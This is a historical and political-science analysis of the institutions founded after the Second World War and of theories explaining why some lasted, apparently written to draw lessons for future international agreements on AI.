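# The Postwar Settlement of 1945: Why Parts of It Lasted and What It Implies for Governing AI

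## What was founded after the Second World War

The postwar settlement of 1945 is the set of treaties, organisations and norms that the victors of the Second World War put in place around its end. They began planning it in 1941, when they were losing, and finished the last large piece in 1949. It includes the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, rules for trade, and the basic texts of human rights and of the law of war. The same governments also tried to put atomic energy under international control and to found an organisation for world trade, but both attempts failed at the time.

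Historians have long studied the postwar settlement for its own sake. More recently, people who work on AI have begun to study it as a precedent. Because many people expect advanced AI to lead at some point to an international agreement, van der Merwe and Hadshar of the research group Forethought wrote *Research note on the UN Charter* to learn from 1945 how earlier agreements came about.

### From the Atlantic Charter to San Francisco

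On 14 August 1941 the American president, Franklin Roosevelt, and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, issued the Atlantic Charter, a list of eight shared aims. The United States was not yet in the war. The Charter was a joint declaration, not a treaty, according to UN Chronicle's *The Story of the Charter* (2025), a reprint of the UN's own 1947 account. The Charter's eighth point mentions, almost in passing, a future "wider and permanent system of general security".

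The Declaration by United Nations followed on 1 January 1942. Twenty-six states at war with Germany, Italy or Japan signed up to the Atlantic Charter's principles, pledged their full resources to the war and promised not to make a separate peace. This wartime alliance later became the basis for membership of the United Nations. According to the organization's *Preparatory Years*, only states that had signed the declaration and declared war by March 1945 were invited to the founding conference.

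In the Moscow Declaration of October 1943, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China first said in an official document that they wanted a general international organisation to keep the peace. The declaration committed them to little else. Each government then had its own experts draft plans for the organisation.

The financial institutions came before the peacekeeping ones. In July 1944, 730 delegates from 44 nations met at a hotel in Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, and wrote the founding articles of two bodies. The IMF was to stabilise currencies, and the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, the core of today's World Bank, was to make long-term loans. Governments still had to ratify the articles. The IMF formally existed from December 1945, with 29 members, and opened for business in March 1947. The World Bank dates the ratification of its articles to 27 December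 1945.

A month after Bretton Woods, the Americans and British met at the Dumbarton Oaks estate in Washington, first with the Soviets and then with the Chinese, to draft a plan for the new organisation. The plan had a General Assembly of all members, a small Security Council, a court and a secretariat, but it left open how the Council would vote. Roosevelt, Churchill and the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, settled this at Yalta in February 1945. They agreed that each of the Council's permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, China, Britain and France) would have a veto, the power to block any non-procedural decision on its own.

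Fifty countries then met in San Francisco from 25 April to 26 June 1945 and signed the UN Charter. The great powers had already settled most of its outline, but the delegates added a system for supervising territories on their way to self-government and gave more weight to economic and social work. Germany surrendered during the conference, and the first atomic test came three weeks after the signing, so nearly everyone who negotiated the Charter did so without knowing about the bomb. The Charter took effect on 24 October.

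### Atomic energy, trade and human rights

The UN General Assembly addressed the atomic bomb in its first numbered resolution, *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems* (1946), which passed on 24 January 1946 with 47 votes in favour, none against and four members not voting. The resolution created the UN Atomic Energy Commission, with one seat for each state on the Security Council plus Canada. The Assembly asked the commission for specific proposals on sharing basic science for peaceful ends, confining atomic energy to peaceful use, removing atomic weapons from national arsenals, and using inspections to protect states that complied from those that cheated. The commission could only make recommendations. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to it that June, never took effect.

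In trade, by contrast, the planned organisation never opened. More than 50 countries were negotiating an International Trade Organization, which was to cover employment, investment and commodity agreements as well as tariffs. A smaller group of 23 did not want to wait, and on 30 October 1947 they signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a package of rules with 45,000 tariff concessions covering about a fifth of world trade. They meant to apply it "provisionally", until the larger organisation opened. The US Congress was hostile to that organisation, and in 1950 the American government, one of the project's main sponsors, gave up on ratification. According to *The GATT years*, published by the World Trade Organization (WTO), the provisional agreement supplied the rules for much of world trade for 47 years, until the WTO opened in 1995.

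Campaign groups at San Francisco had helped to get the Charter to mention human rights and provide for a commission on them. That commission, chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt, the late president's widow, drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The General Assembly adopted it on 10 December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions, among them the Soviet bloc, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Its thirty articles include freedom from torture and the right to education. Because the Declaration is a resolution, states did not take on a treaty obligation by voting for it. Most of its content was turned into binding law only by two treaties adopted in 1966.

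One day before the Declaration, the Assembly had adopted the Genocide Convention, a treaty that obliges states to prevent and punish genocide in peace and in war. It defines genocide as certain acts, including killing, committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. The Convention came into force in 1951.

The four Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949 were the last in the series. Switzerland convened the conference outside the UN, and the Red Cross had prepared the drafts. Three of the conventions revised older treaties on wounded soldiers, on the wounded and shipwrecked at sea, and on prisoners of war. The fourth, on civilians in enemy hands, was new. All four share an article that sets minimum rules for civil wars, which earlier treaties had barely covered. Every UN member state has since joined all four conventions.

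### What "lasting" can mean

An institution founded in this period can be said to have lasted if it still exists, if its rules still bind anyone, or if it still serves its founders' purpose. People switch between these meanings without noticing, though they can lead to very different answers.

The UN's founders wanted the Security Council to have troops at its disposal. Under Article 43 of the Charter, the Council was to negotiate agreements in which member states committed forces. Under Articles 46 and 47, a Military Staff Committee made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff was to help command them. No Article 43 agreement exists. The UN's legal record of how the Council applied the article lists a single attempt at a plan, the committee's report of April 1947.

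The Military Staff Committee still exists and meets often. Its chair passes each month from one permanent member to the next in English alphabetical order, as the United Nations' *Committee Format* sets out. Article 43 also remains in the Charter, but there is nothing to apply it to. Harvard Law School's *Arts 43–47 Primer* (2024) finds that the committee has never formally helped the Council in the way the Charter intended. Van der Merwe and Hadshar can therefore correctly call it effectively defunct by 1948, even though the UN published a rota of its chairs for 2020.

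The GATT was the opposite case, since its rules governed trade for decades while the organisation meant to house them did not exist. The IMF, a third case, outlived the system of currency convertibility it was founded alongside, which ended in 1971 according to Ghizoni of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. Some bodies were meant to be temporary, such as the agency that 44 nations set up in November 1943 to feed and resettle victims of the war, and their closing should not be counted as a failure. A count of surviving organisations would include the Military Staff Committee as a success and miss the trade rules of 1947.

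### Significance, persistence and contingency

Something can also last a long time and make little difference, either because it does little or because it would have come about anyway. The philosopher William MacAskill separates these factors in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), and *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) defines them more formally. The significance of a state of affairs that an event brings about is the average value it adds per unit of time, which can be negative. Its persistence is how long it lasts. Its contingency is the share of that time in which the world would not have been in that state without the event. Multiplying the three gives the value that the event is responsible for.

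Suppose a conference in 1945 adopts a rule that does 5 units of good a year and lasts 80 years, for a total value of 400 units. Suppose also that without the conference, governments would have adopted the same rule in 1965 and it would have ended on the same date. The conference is then responsible for only the first 20 of the 80 years. The rule's contingency is 20/80, or 0.25, and the conference gets credit for 5 × 80 × 0.25 = 100 units. If another rule does only 2 units of good a year for 60 years, but nobody else would have adopted it, its contingency is 1 and its makers get credit for 2 × 60 × 1 = 120 units.

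If the first rule had lasted 800 years and would still have come 20 years late, contingency would fall to 0.025 and the credit would stay at 100. Extra durability adds no credit when an event only brought the rule's start forward. The result also depends heavily on when the rule is assumed to end. If the later version would have lasted 80 years too, to 2045, the conference only moved the same 80 years earlier, and the net gain is zero. Nobody knows what would have happened, so the estimate should be an average over guesses. With even odds between a 20-year delay and no rule at all, the expected number of years to credit is 50, and contingency is 0.625.

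MacAskill and colleagues offer this as a heuristic, and say that other methods may suit other cases better. Contingency is the hardest part to judge, since it requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. Plant (2023), reviewing the book in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, doubts that any of its historical examples convincingly scores on all three measures. MacAskill's longest example is the abolition of slavery. Plant generously grants that the early abolitionists brought it forward by 300 years, but replies that this is still very short for someone who wants to show that people can shape the next million years. That is a good objection to claims about the next million years, but it has much less force against a claim about eighty years, since a delay of two decades is a quarter of that time.

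### Windows and molten glass

High contingency requires a time when things could have gone more than one way. A window is a short period in which rules that are normally hard to change can be made or remade. Political scientists call it a critical juncture, and Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, spoke of "plastic hours" in history. The essay *Make America Again* opens with Scholem's remark and adds that such hours are rare, usually need a crisis, and can be wasted.

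MacAskill compares this to molten glass. A glassblower can give hot glass almost any shape, but once it cools, it can be broken but hardly bent. One of his examples is the US Constitution, which was written in 116 days and amended eleven times within about six years, but only once in the half century before his book came out. The UN Charter seems to have followed a similar pattern, as states have barely altered it since 1945.

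MacAskill thinks society as a whole can still be reshaped. According to the summary in Prospect's *The philosophical necessity of long-term thinking* (2022), his reasons are that rival moral outlooks are still competing, that ideas can now travel between all human societies, and that the first ground rules for AI could be vital if AI later slips out of human control.

Glass cools and hardens whatever anyone does, but whether institutions also harden inevitably is in dispute. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, the philosopher Schliesser (2022) identifies three contentious claims in the argument: that society is plastic now, that people can shape the values of the future, and that history tends to run from early plasticity to later rigidity. The historical examples also don't fit the metaphor neatly. Americans added three amendments to their constitution between 1865 and 1870 and four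 more between 1913 and 1920, long after the metaphor suggests it should have become rigid. The World Trade Organization was founded in 1995, with no world war to make institutions malleable again. Plant adds that people always think their own time is special, and that MacAskill himself has argued elsewhere against the idea that the present is the hinge of history.

The claim that 1945 was a window of opportunity is circular if the only evidence for it is how much was founded then. To explain the founding, the claim has to rest on signs that someone could have spotted in advance. It also has to be checked against cases where those signs were present and the institution still failed. The International Trade Organization is an obvious candidate.

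### Kinds of evidence

Theories of why settlements last are useful mainly for what they rule out. For example, if a settlement lasts because the strongest state restrains itself, there should be trouble when that state stops doing so. Such predictions can be checked against earlier settlements, such as those of 1815 and 1919, but there have been so few wars on this scale that it is easier to find evidence against a theory than to confirm one.

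Negotiating records are the best evidence on whether the outcome could have been different, because they show which alternatives were considered and when each was dropped. But they need careful reading. American sources describe the UN Charter as essentially an American product, partly because British officials chose to let the Americans take the credit so that the US public would support it, as van der Merwe and Hadshar report, drawing on later archival work. Operating records, such as votes, vetoes, loans and rulings, show whether governments still follow a rule once it disadvantages them.

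Survey experiments provide evidence about norms, which leave few records. Researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a scenario, such as a war in which a nuclear strike would save soldiers' lives, and compare their answers. Random assignment lets researchers attribute differences in the answers to differences between the versions. But this shows only what affects survey answers, which may differ from what a president does in a crisis.

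Statistics on hundreds of organisations, or on two centuries of wars, can show whether the survival of parts of the 1945 settlement is unusual or about what one should expect. They are less useful for explaining why those parts lasted, since long-lived organisations differ from short-lived ones in many ways at once. Large wars are also rare enough that several decades without one could be luck. Applying any of these findings to AI also requires an argument by analogy, which is only as good as the match between the conditions that mattered in the 1940s and those that hold now.

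## Theories of why postwar settlements last

In *After Victory*, the American political scientist John Ikenberry (2000) built an influential theory of postwar settlements by asking why a state would accept rules that limit its power right after winning a major war. At that moment, the state is probably stronger, relative to all others, than it will ever be again.

### The bargain of strategic restraint

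The winner of a war starts with what Ikenberry calls a windfall of power. It can use its strength to dominate other states dispute by dispute, abandon them and go home, or try to turn its temporary lead into an arrangement they will support even after the lead shrinks.

Weaker states fear that the leading state will dominate or abandon them. They also have a reason to stall, since the leader's power will presumably decline and they might get a better deal later. To bring them in early, the leader offers to bind itself, which is called strategic restraint. It joins permanent organisations, accepts rules on how and when it may use its power, and gives the others a say. In return, they commit themselves to an order that suits the leader.

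The trade benefits the leader only if the leader gives enough weight to the future. Suppose domination would bring it 10 units a year for ten years and 2 a year after that, once the others have caught up, while restraint would bring 6 a year indefinitely. At a discount rate of 5%, meaning that a gain counts for about 5% less for each year of waiting, domination is worth about 102 units today and restraint 120. At 10%, domination is worth about 69 and restraint 60, so a leader that discounts the future this heavily would gain more by dominating.

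Ikenberry compares a lasting postwar settlement to a domestic constitution. Under a constitution, the loser of an election can accept defeat because the winner cannot use one victory to shut the loser out for good. International institutions can do something similar if they "limit the returns to power", so that a state's strength at one moment does not determine everything that follows.

The others also have to believe the promise. Ikenberry thinks two conditions help. A wide gap in power gives the leader more to offer and the weaker states more to fear. Democracy makes commitments more credible, because foreigners can watch decisions being made and lobby over them. Once democracies have joined a set of institutions, they add further commitments and links, and it becomes harder to switch to another way of organising their relations. The leader need not be generous, and Ikenberry says that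 after 1945 the United States tried to lock others in while leaving itself as free as possible.

The condition about democracy is the most doubtful. In *Pushing Restraint*, a review of the book, the historian Roberts (2001) recalls that nineteenth-century European statesmen often despaired of British parliamentary governments, which could not commit their successors to binding agreements. Although a legislature can make a commitment hard to leave, it can also stop a government from making one.

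### The settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945

Ikenberry's list of great settlements begins with 1648 and 1713, when the victors mainly tried to separate the major powers and balance them against each other. He finds that victors made serious use of binding institutions only from 1815 on, so he compares three cases in detail.

| Settlement | Distribution of power | Binding device | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
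| 1815 | Britain ahead at sea and in finance, Russia strongest on land | An alliance of the victors with regular meetings | Regular congresses until 1822; no war between great powers until 1854 |
| 1919 | United States richest, but demobilising fast; Britain and France still world powers | The League of Nations | Opened in 1920, failed as a security body by 1936, closed in 1946 |
| 1945 | United States far ahead, except where the Soviet army stood | The UN for nearly everyone; economic bodies and alliances among America's partners | Most of the organisations still exist in 2026 |

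In 1815, after defeating Napoleon, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed to keep meeting. Other scholars had long called this practice the Concert of Europe, as the historian Roland notes in another review of *After Victory*. A proposed general guarantee of security failed. Ikenberry blames the kinds of government involved, above all that of Tsar Alexander of Russia, whose foreign policy was too personal and eccentric for anyone to rely on. The formal congresses soon broke down over whether the powers should help each other suppress revolutions, but the powers kept consulting each other, and no two great powers fought each other until the Crimean War.

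Four years of war left the American president, Woodrow Wilson, in a position to propose a much more ambitious settlement. In Article 10 of the Covenant, the League of Nations' founding treaty, members promised to protect each other's territory and independence against outside aggression. Ikenberry thinks a deal was within reach, since most of the Western victors were democracies and the Europeans wanted an American security commitment.

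The United States never ratified the 1919 peace treaty, which contained the League of Nations Covenant and needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Republicans led by Henry Cabot Lodge would accept it only with reservations, the most important being that Article 10 would not oblige the United States to act unless Congress agreed in each case. Wilson refused and urged Democrats to vote against the amended version. In the last vote, in March 1920, 49 senators voted in favour and 35 against, seven votes short of the required majority. A separate American and British promise to defend France against Germany also lapsed, leaving the Europeans abandoned, as they had feared.

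The League of Nations opened without the United States, its main sponsor, and its rules left most hard decisions to individual governments. Most decisions needed the agreement of every member present. In 1921 the members accepted that each of them would judge for itself whether another had broken the Covenant. The League had no troops, and its Council could only recommend military action. Its two strongest members also wanted different things from it. France wanted protection against Germany, while Britain had an empire to defend and did not much want to police continental Europe.

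Because of these weaknesses, the League failed when great powers attacked other countries. Japan began to seize Manchuria in September 1931 and used its own vote to block a Council resolution telling it to withdraw. The League sent a commission to investigate, and the Assembly endorsed the commission's findings against Japan in February 1933, seventeen months after the invasion began. Japan left the League, and the members imposed no sanctions.

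League members imposed economic sanctions on Italy when it invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, but they left out oil, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian ships. Britain and France still hoped for Italian help against Germany, which had left the League in 1933. They also knew that the United States, as a non-member, could keep selling oil to Italy whatever they decided. Italy conquered Ethiopia, and the members lifted the sanctions in July 1936. After that, governments stopped taking the League seriously as protection, though it formally existed for another ten years.

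Ikenberry attributes the failure of the 1919 settlement mostly to accidents: Wilson's stubborn convictions, poorly used American power and missed opportunities, made worse by conflicts of interest among the allies. The treaty fell only seven votes short in the Senate, but it is much less clear that American membership would have saved the League. Under Lodge's reservations, Congress would still have had to choose to act over Manchuria or Ethiopia, and nothing in the Covenant could have forced it to. The states that could have enforced the rules repeatedly found enforcement too great a burden. American absence made enforcement harder for the others, but it was probably not the only obstacle. Parts of the settlement did last, including the International Labour Organization, which was also founded in 1919 and still operates.

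By 1945 the American lead was far larger. Ikenberry argues that no state had ever been so dominant after so great a war, or tried so thoroughly to build institutions. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the founding of the Bretton Woods bodies, the UN, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) and the US-Japan alliance. European governments, much weaker than before the war, were keen to secure both American commitments and limits on American power.

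Roberts objects that this lead had an obvious limit, since the United States could do nothing about the Soviet army's control of Eastern Europe. Roland explains that Ikenberry deals with this by describing two orders, one based on traditional power for conflicts with the communist bloc and one based on shared rules and dispute procedures for conflicts among America's partners. Strategic restraint is a theory of the Western order, and it fits the UN badly. The Soviet Union was a dictatorship with a permanent seat on the Security Council, so by Ikenberry's conditions its commitments should not have been very credible. The theory does not explain why the Council has lasted anyway.

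### Power and the Soviet threat

Realists, who hold that relations between states follow from the distribution of power, think institutions contributed much less to making settlements last. In one version, associated with Robert Gilpin, the strongest state sets the rules after a great war and enforces them with rewards and threats. As its power declines, the rules break down, until another great war produces a new leader and a new settlement. In another version, states ally against whoever threatens them most. On this view, the Western states stayed together because of the Soviet Union and should have drifted apart without it.

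Ikenberry admits that the Cold War makes his own theory hard to judge, because American allies had a shared enemy throughout the period when institutions were supposedly holding them together. The useful test came after 1991, when the Soviet Union was gone and the United States was even more dominant. Some realists expected NATO to decay and Germany and Japan to begin balancing against the United States. By 2000 neither had happened. NATO had expanded, and cooperation among the industrial democracies had deepened in some areas.

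That counts against the simplest version of the threat theory, but Ikenberry reports that realists had other explanations. The United States may have been so far ahead that balancing against it was hopeless, or it may have used its money and military protection to buy off potential rivals. Either could have produced the same peaceful 1990s. The test was also short, since NATO had no obvious enemy for little more than two decades before Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and went on to launch a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

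In another realist objection, Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, calls the book a "hugely successful first step" in explaining restraint by victors, but doubts that institutions effectively limit a dominant state's power. If the United States complied only when doing so required little sacrifice, the rules reflected its preferences and did little to change them. Showing that the rules constrained it would require cases where it made real sacrifices to obey them. A critique published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that attempts to build a liberal order often accommodated illiberal practices. The more such exceptions the United States made, the less its restraint can explain why the order lasted.

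Glaser (2019) objects instead that the usual idea of a liberal international order covers relations between members but leaves out their relations with other states. A bargain between the United States and its allies may explain why France and West Germany did not fight each other, but it does much less to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not.

John Mearsheimer argued in *Bound to Fail* (2019) that the order had flaws from the start that would eventually destroy it. This claim is difficult to test without a date, because a collapse after either twenty or eighty years would confirm it.

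### Early choices that become expensive to undo

Once an institution is established, it may need neither American restraint nor American power to last. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, defines path dependence as a process in which each step along a path makes further steps along it more likely, because switching to an alternative keeps getting harder.

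He illustrates this with an urn containing one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from one half to two thirds. After a second red, it is three quarters. But once the urn holds fifty of each, another red ball raises the share of red only from 50% to about 50.5%. Chance therefore has a large effect on the proportions early on and very little later. The proportions always settle eventually, but nobody can predict where.

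Institutions are hard to change for several reasons. They are expensive to set up. People learn to work with them, build careers and relationships around them, and plan on everyone else continuing to use them. Politicians who change them face the drawbacks quickly, while the benefits often go to their successors. Pierson quotes David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, refusing to spend political capital on what would be "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Founders also deliberately make rules hard to change, to constrain rivals who may later take over. Pierson's examples include the European Union's unanimity rules.

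He reports some evidence from American voluntary associations. The political scientist Theda Skocpol tracked 40 very large ones founded before 1900. Nineteen kept a membership above about 1% of the American population for at least five decades, and ten were still above it a century or more after their founding. But these associations had already become enormous, so they are weak evidence of how typical organisations fare.

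Pierson's argument should apply to relations between states, but less strongly. Governments also find it hard to switch institutions. But Pierson writes mainly about domestic institutions, which people often cannot leave and whose rules the state ultimately enforces, whereas Japan could simply leave the League of Nations. He also thinks competition is mostly too weak to discipline political institutions, though he allows that it may matter more in international relations.

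Strategic restraint and path dependence partly overlap, and Ikenberry uses both to explain why the 1945 institutions lasted. They lead to different predictions about what happens when the leading state stops restraining itself. If its restraint was holding the order together, the order should weaken fairly soon, but if the institutions lasted because they were expensive and difficult to replace, they could continue for decades without that restraint.

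### Windows and near misses

In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), Capoccia and Kelemen define more precisely the window in which a path is set. People's choices during the window must be much more likely to affect the outcome than they were before or will be afterwards, and the window must be short compared with the process it starts. They accept that a decade may count as a window for something observed a century later. The founding years from 1941 to 1949 are in roughly that proportion to the nearly eight decades since.

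Under this definition, a window belongs to a particular institution, so even during a general upheaval, a year can be open for monetary rules and closed for the control of weapons. A change also doesn't count as a window if slow trends had already made it increasingly likely. It is then only a tipping point, and the leaders at the time may have had little influence over it. The long rise of the American economy could have been such a trend in 1945.

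A period when reform is possible can end with nothing changed. Capoccia and Kelemen call it a near miss when leaders had a realistic chance of reform, considered it and rejected it. Leaving such cases out biases the comparison. For example, American power, wartime goodwill and exhausted allies were the background to every institution founded in the 1940s, but also to the failed plans for atomic energy and world trade.

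Capoccia and Kelemen also think models borrowed from economics, like the urn, overrate small accidents and neglect power. In those models, drivers on an island settle on one side of the road by chance and imitation. But in Europe, Paris imposed a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it to much of the continent. For 1945, this suggests studying a small number of powerful officials and the records of which options they had.

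### Institutions designed for a problem

A simpler explanation is that states get the institutions they need. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) treats governments as goal-seeking actors who design an institution to solve a particular problem of cooperation. They choose who may join, which issues it covers, how centralised it is, who controls its decisions and how flexible its rules are. The paper explains differences in these choices by four characteristics of the problem: how hard it is for the states to agree on dividing the gains, how many states there are, how tempting it is to cheat, and how uncertain the states are.

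Governments that cannot foresee economic conditions, for instance, would want rules that let them suspend an obligation in an emergency. A rigid agreement might look stronger but collapse in the first crisis. The theory mainly explains how institutions begin, but it also implies that an institution should survive for as long as its design suits its problem, and that flexible institutions should be more likely to survive when the problem changes.

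Pierson warns that an institution's usefulness today does not show that anyone created it for that use, or that a discarded alternative would have worked worse. The only way to find out is to look at the founding. The two views make opposite predictions about badly designed institutions. States should fix or drop them if institutions last because of their design, but keep them if institutions last because replacing them is difficult.

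### When members replace an institution

A small model combines several of these explanations. Suppose the members of an organisation could negotiate a better one at a one-off cost. They do so only if the present value of the gain exceeds that cost. If the gain continues forever, its present value is the annual amount divided by the discount rate.

At a discount rate of 5%, a permanent gain of 2 a year is worth 2/0.05, or 40. If negotiating a replacement costs 60, members keep the old institution even though everyone agrees that they could do better. They would replace it for a gain of 4 a year, which is worth 80. The break-even gain is 0.05 × 60, or 3 a year, so an institution survives if it is less than 3 a year worse than the best available alternative.

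Path dependence raises the cost of change. If members' investments in the old rules push that cost from 60 to 100, the break-even gain rises from 3 to 5 a year, and a gain of 4 is no longer enough to end the institution. Impatience also makes change less likely. At a discount rate of 10%, a gain of 4 a year is worth only 40, which is less than the original cost of 60. Even at 5%, a government has to count about 29 years of benefits before that gain covers a cost of 60, and few politicians plan that far ahead.

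A great war can do the opposite. If it has already wrecked the old arrangements and brought the victors together to negotiate for other reasons, the cost might fall to 10 and the break-even point to 0.5. Governments will then replace almost anything that works a little badly. In this model, a window is a period when replacement is easy, whether or not people are wise at the time.

So far the members have acted as one. Suppose instead that there are five, each able to block the change, and that they split the cost of 60 equally, at 12 each. Four would each gain 1.5 a year and the fifth would lose 2. The total gain is still 4 a year, worth 80, so the group comes out ahead by 20. Each of the four gains 30 − 12 = 18, but the fifth loses 40 + 12 = 52, so it blocks the change.

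The other four members could in principle compensate the fifth, since together they gain 72 and compensation would take only 52. But the payments might have to continue for decades, and the fifth member would have to trust future governments to keep paying after it gave up its power to block changes. Requiring every member's approval makes agreement harder even when no member clearly loses. If each of five members has an independent 80% chance of approving a change, the chance that all five approve is about 33%.

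Economists have modelled a further reason that members block reforms: they fear what a reform would lead to. Take a member that would gain 4 a year from a reform, worth 80, and pay 12 towards the cost, for a net gain of 68. Suppose it fears that reopening the rules could lead straight to a second change that leaves it 6 a year worse off than today. That would be a loss of 120, or 132 with the same 12 added. The member will block the reform if it puts the chance of the second change above 34%. A government can therefore vote against a proposal it likes, and a bad institution can survive because its members distrust what the others will do next. The same economists stress that complete standstill is rare. Most institutions keep changing, in directions that depend on where they started.

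The right to block changes protects an organisation's legal text better than its importance. Members who cannot amend the rules can often leave them in place and cooperate through other arrangements, much as the GATT's founders went ahead without the larger International Trade Organization. The model therefore predicts that many organisations will continue to exist even though few governments use them.

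### Ikenberry's second thoughts

The theory of strategic restraint does not account for a leader that no longer wants the bargain, a gap that became visible in 2016. In *Liberal World*, Daniel Deudney and Ikenberry found it stunning that the order's leading patrons, the United States and Britain, had chosen to undermine their own system. In the original theory, democracies were the members whose commitments should be hardest to reverse.

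In *The end of liberal international order?*, Ikenberry (2018) attributed the order's troubles to a "crisis of success". The United States and its partners had built the order inside one half of the Cold War world, and after 1991 it spread to many more countries with more varied aims. The old bargains about who led and who paid no longer suited the membership, and members' sense of belonging to a protective community weakened. He saw a choice between returning to a small group of democracies with deep commitments and keeping a large group with shallow commitments on problems such as pandemics and weapons of mass destruction.

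Ikenberry reassessed the book in *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), in light of the Iraq War, the rise of China and what he called the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the order. He has conceded that he originally overstated the case for continuity after 1989.

In a February 2026 interview, *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0* (Maben, 2026), Ikenberry said the order had become more likely to collapse because the American government was now trying to dismantle it rather than just neglecting it. Yet he still called its institutions "very hard to kill". He said a president could hollow out NATO but could not formally leave it without an act of Congress. He expected other bodies to carry on with less money or more Chinese influence. He thought Canada, Japan and the larger European states had their own reasons to keep the institutions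 going until an American government returned to them, though after two Trump presidencies those states would trust it less.

This theory differs considerably from the one in *After Victory*. It no longer relies on the leader's restraint, only on a legal barrier to exit and the interests of the other members, which makes it much closer to Pierson's. It also explains survival only in the weakest sense, that the institution continues to exist. NATO could lose most of its function and still exist, much as the UN's Military Staff Committee does.

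### What three cases can show

Ikenberry's two conditions, a large gap in power and a large share of democracies, were both strongest in 1945. Many other factors were also at their greatest then, including the destructiveness of weapons, the size of governments and the number of earlier failures to learn from, so three cases cannot show which of these factors explain the outcome. A factor with no connection to the outcome has a one in six chance of rising steadily across three cases, and anything that grew throughout the nineteenth and twentieth centuries is certain to do so.

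The settlements' lifetimes also don't match the conditions as neatly. More democracies took part in the settlement of 1919 than in that of 1815, but peace between the great powers lasted only about 20 years after 1919, compared with 39 years after 1815. Ikenberry can explain this by treating 1919 as an accident. He may well be right, but that leaves only two of the three cases to support his theory.

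The cases also influenced each other. The planners of the 1940s had watched the League fail and tried to avoid its mistakes, so 1945 was in part a response to 1919 rather than an independent case. Roberts questions the selection too, asking why the book leaves out the congresses of 1856 and 1878, when the European powers managed the decline of the Ottoman Empire for about half a century without what he regards as a major war. Russia and the Ottomans did fight in 1877, so the peace was less complete than he suggests, but the congresses were serious attempts at order and belong in the comparison. He also finds terms such as "leading state" and "institution" too loose to mean the same thing in 1815 and 1945.

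Looking inside the 1945 settlement helps, because it contains many institutions with different members, rules and fates. The theories make different predictions about them:

- If strategic restraint explains the settlement, the negotiating records should show the United States giving up advantages that it could have kept, and weaker states joining because it did. It should later have obeyed some rules at real cost, and the institutions should weaken when it stops.
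- If democracy makes commitments stick, bodies made up mainly of democracies should hold together better than those that included the Soviet Union.
- Realists should find rules bending or ending whenever they no longer suit the United States, and cooperation among its allies loosening after 1991.
- Path dependence implies that institutions outlive their original purpose, that their rules become harder to change with age, and that older organisations are less likely to close than young ones.
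- If the 1940s were a window, the records should show realistic alternatives that a few officials dropped late in the negotiations. The failed plans should differ from the successful ones in some way visible beforehand.
- If good design is what matters, flexible agreements should survive shocks better than rigid ones, and states should close organisations whose problems have gone away.
- If members fear what a reform would lead to, governments that say they want change should still avoid reopening founding treaties, and should reinterpret the old text instead.
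- If the cost of replacement protects institutions, most closures should come when a war or some other shock has already disrupted the old arrangements. In calmer times, members should work around bad institutions more often than they abolish them.

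## The making and survival of the United Nations Charter

The UN Charter is a good first test of these theories because American and British officials left drafts and minutes from almost every stage of writing it. Van der Merwe and Hadshar spent only 20 hours on their note about the Charter, and no expert reviewed it, so its claims need checking against the original documents. Most hold up, but a few important ones don't.

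### Drafting in Washington and London

Leo Pasvolsky, an economist at the State Department, began planning a new world organisation in 1939. The work mostly stopped after war broke out and resumed in early 1942, when the department set up a subcommittee. The subcommittee met 45 times in nine months, and Roosevelt received a preliminary draft in March 1943. According to van der Merwe and Hadshar, the American draft of 29 December 1943 already had all the basics of the Charter, including a veto for the four big powers.

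The veto was still an open question. The draft appears in the US State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to President Roosevelt*, in which Cordell Hull admitted that the drafters had not reached firm conclusions on several crucial points. They offered two voting rules for enforcement decisions. One required all four permanent members to agree. The other required only three, so a great power could be outvoted on a question of war. The drafters listed three versions of what the outvoted power would owe the others, ranging from full compliance to not obstructing them. On 3 February 1944 Roosevelt gave the draft his general approval and initialled the memorandum "OK FDR".

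In *Delivering on Ideas*, the historian Ehrhardt uses British government files to trace a parallel effort in London. From the spring of 1942, a Foreign Office department under the diplomat Gladwyn Jebb worked on a "Four Power Plan", which put the great powers at the centre of a wider organisation. Charles Webster, a historian of the Congress of Vienna, became fully involved in early 1944. He opposed repeating the League's guarantee of every member's territory, which governments had refused to honour, and preferred to let the great powers judge each case. Jebb proposed the Military Staff Committee after his planners had decided that no great power would accept an international police force.

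Winston Churchill barely took part. On 7 July 1944 he left a War Cabinet meeting just before ministers turned to the plans, remarking that he was "rather lukewarm" about the peace of the world. They approved the plans without him.

American participants later gave the British little credit. Hull wrote in his memoirs that all the essential points of his draft had survived the negotiations. Another American account, which van der Merwe and Hadshar quote from Stephen Schlesinger's history *Act of Creation*, describes the British contribution as just some lengthy notes. Ehrhardt argues that the British and American plans together formed the basis of the agreement. His evidence is better because he relies on dated papers from the time, while Hull was looking back on his own achievement.

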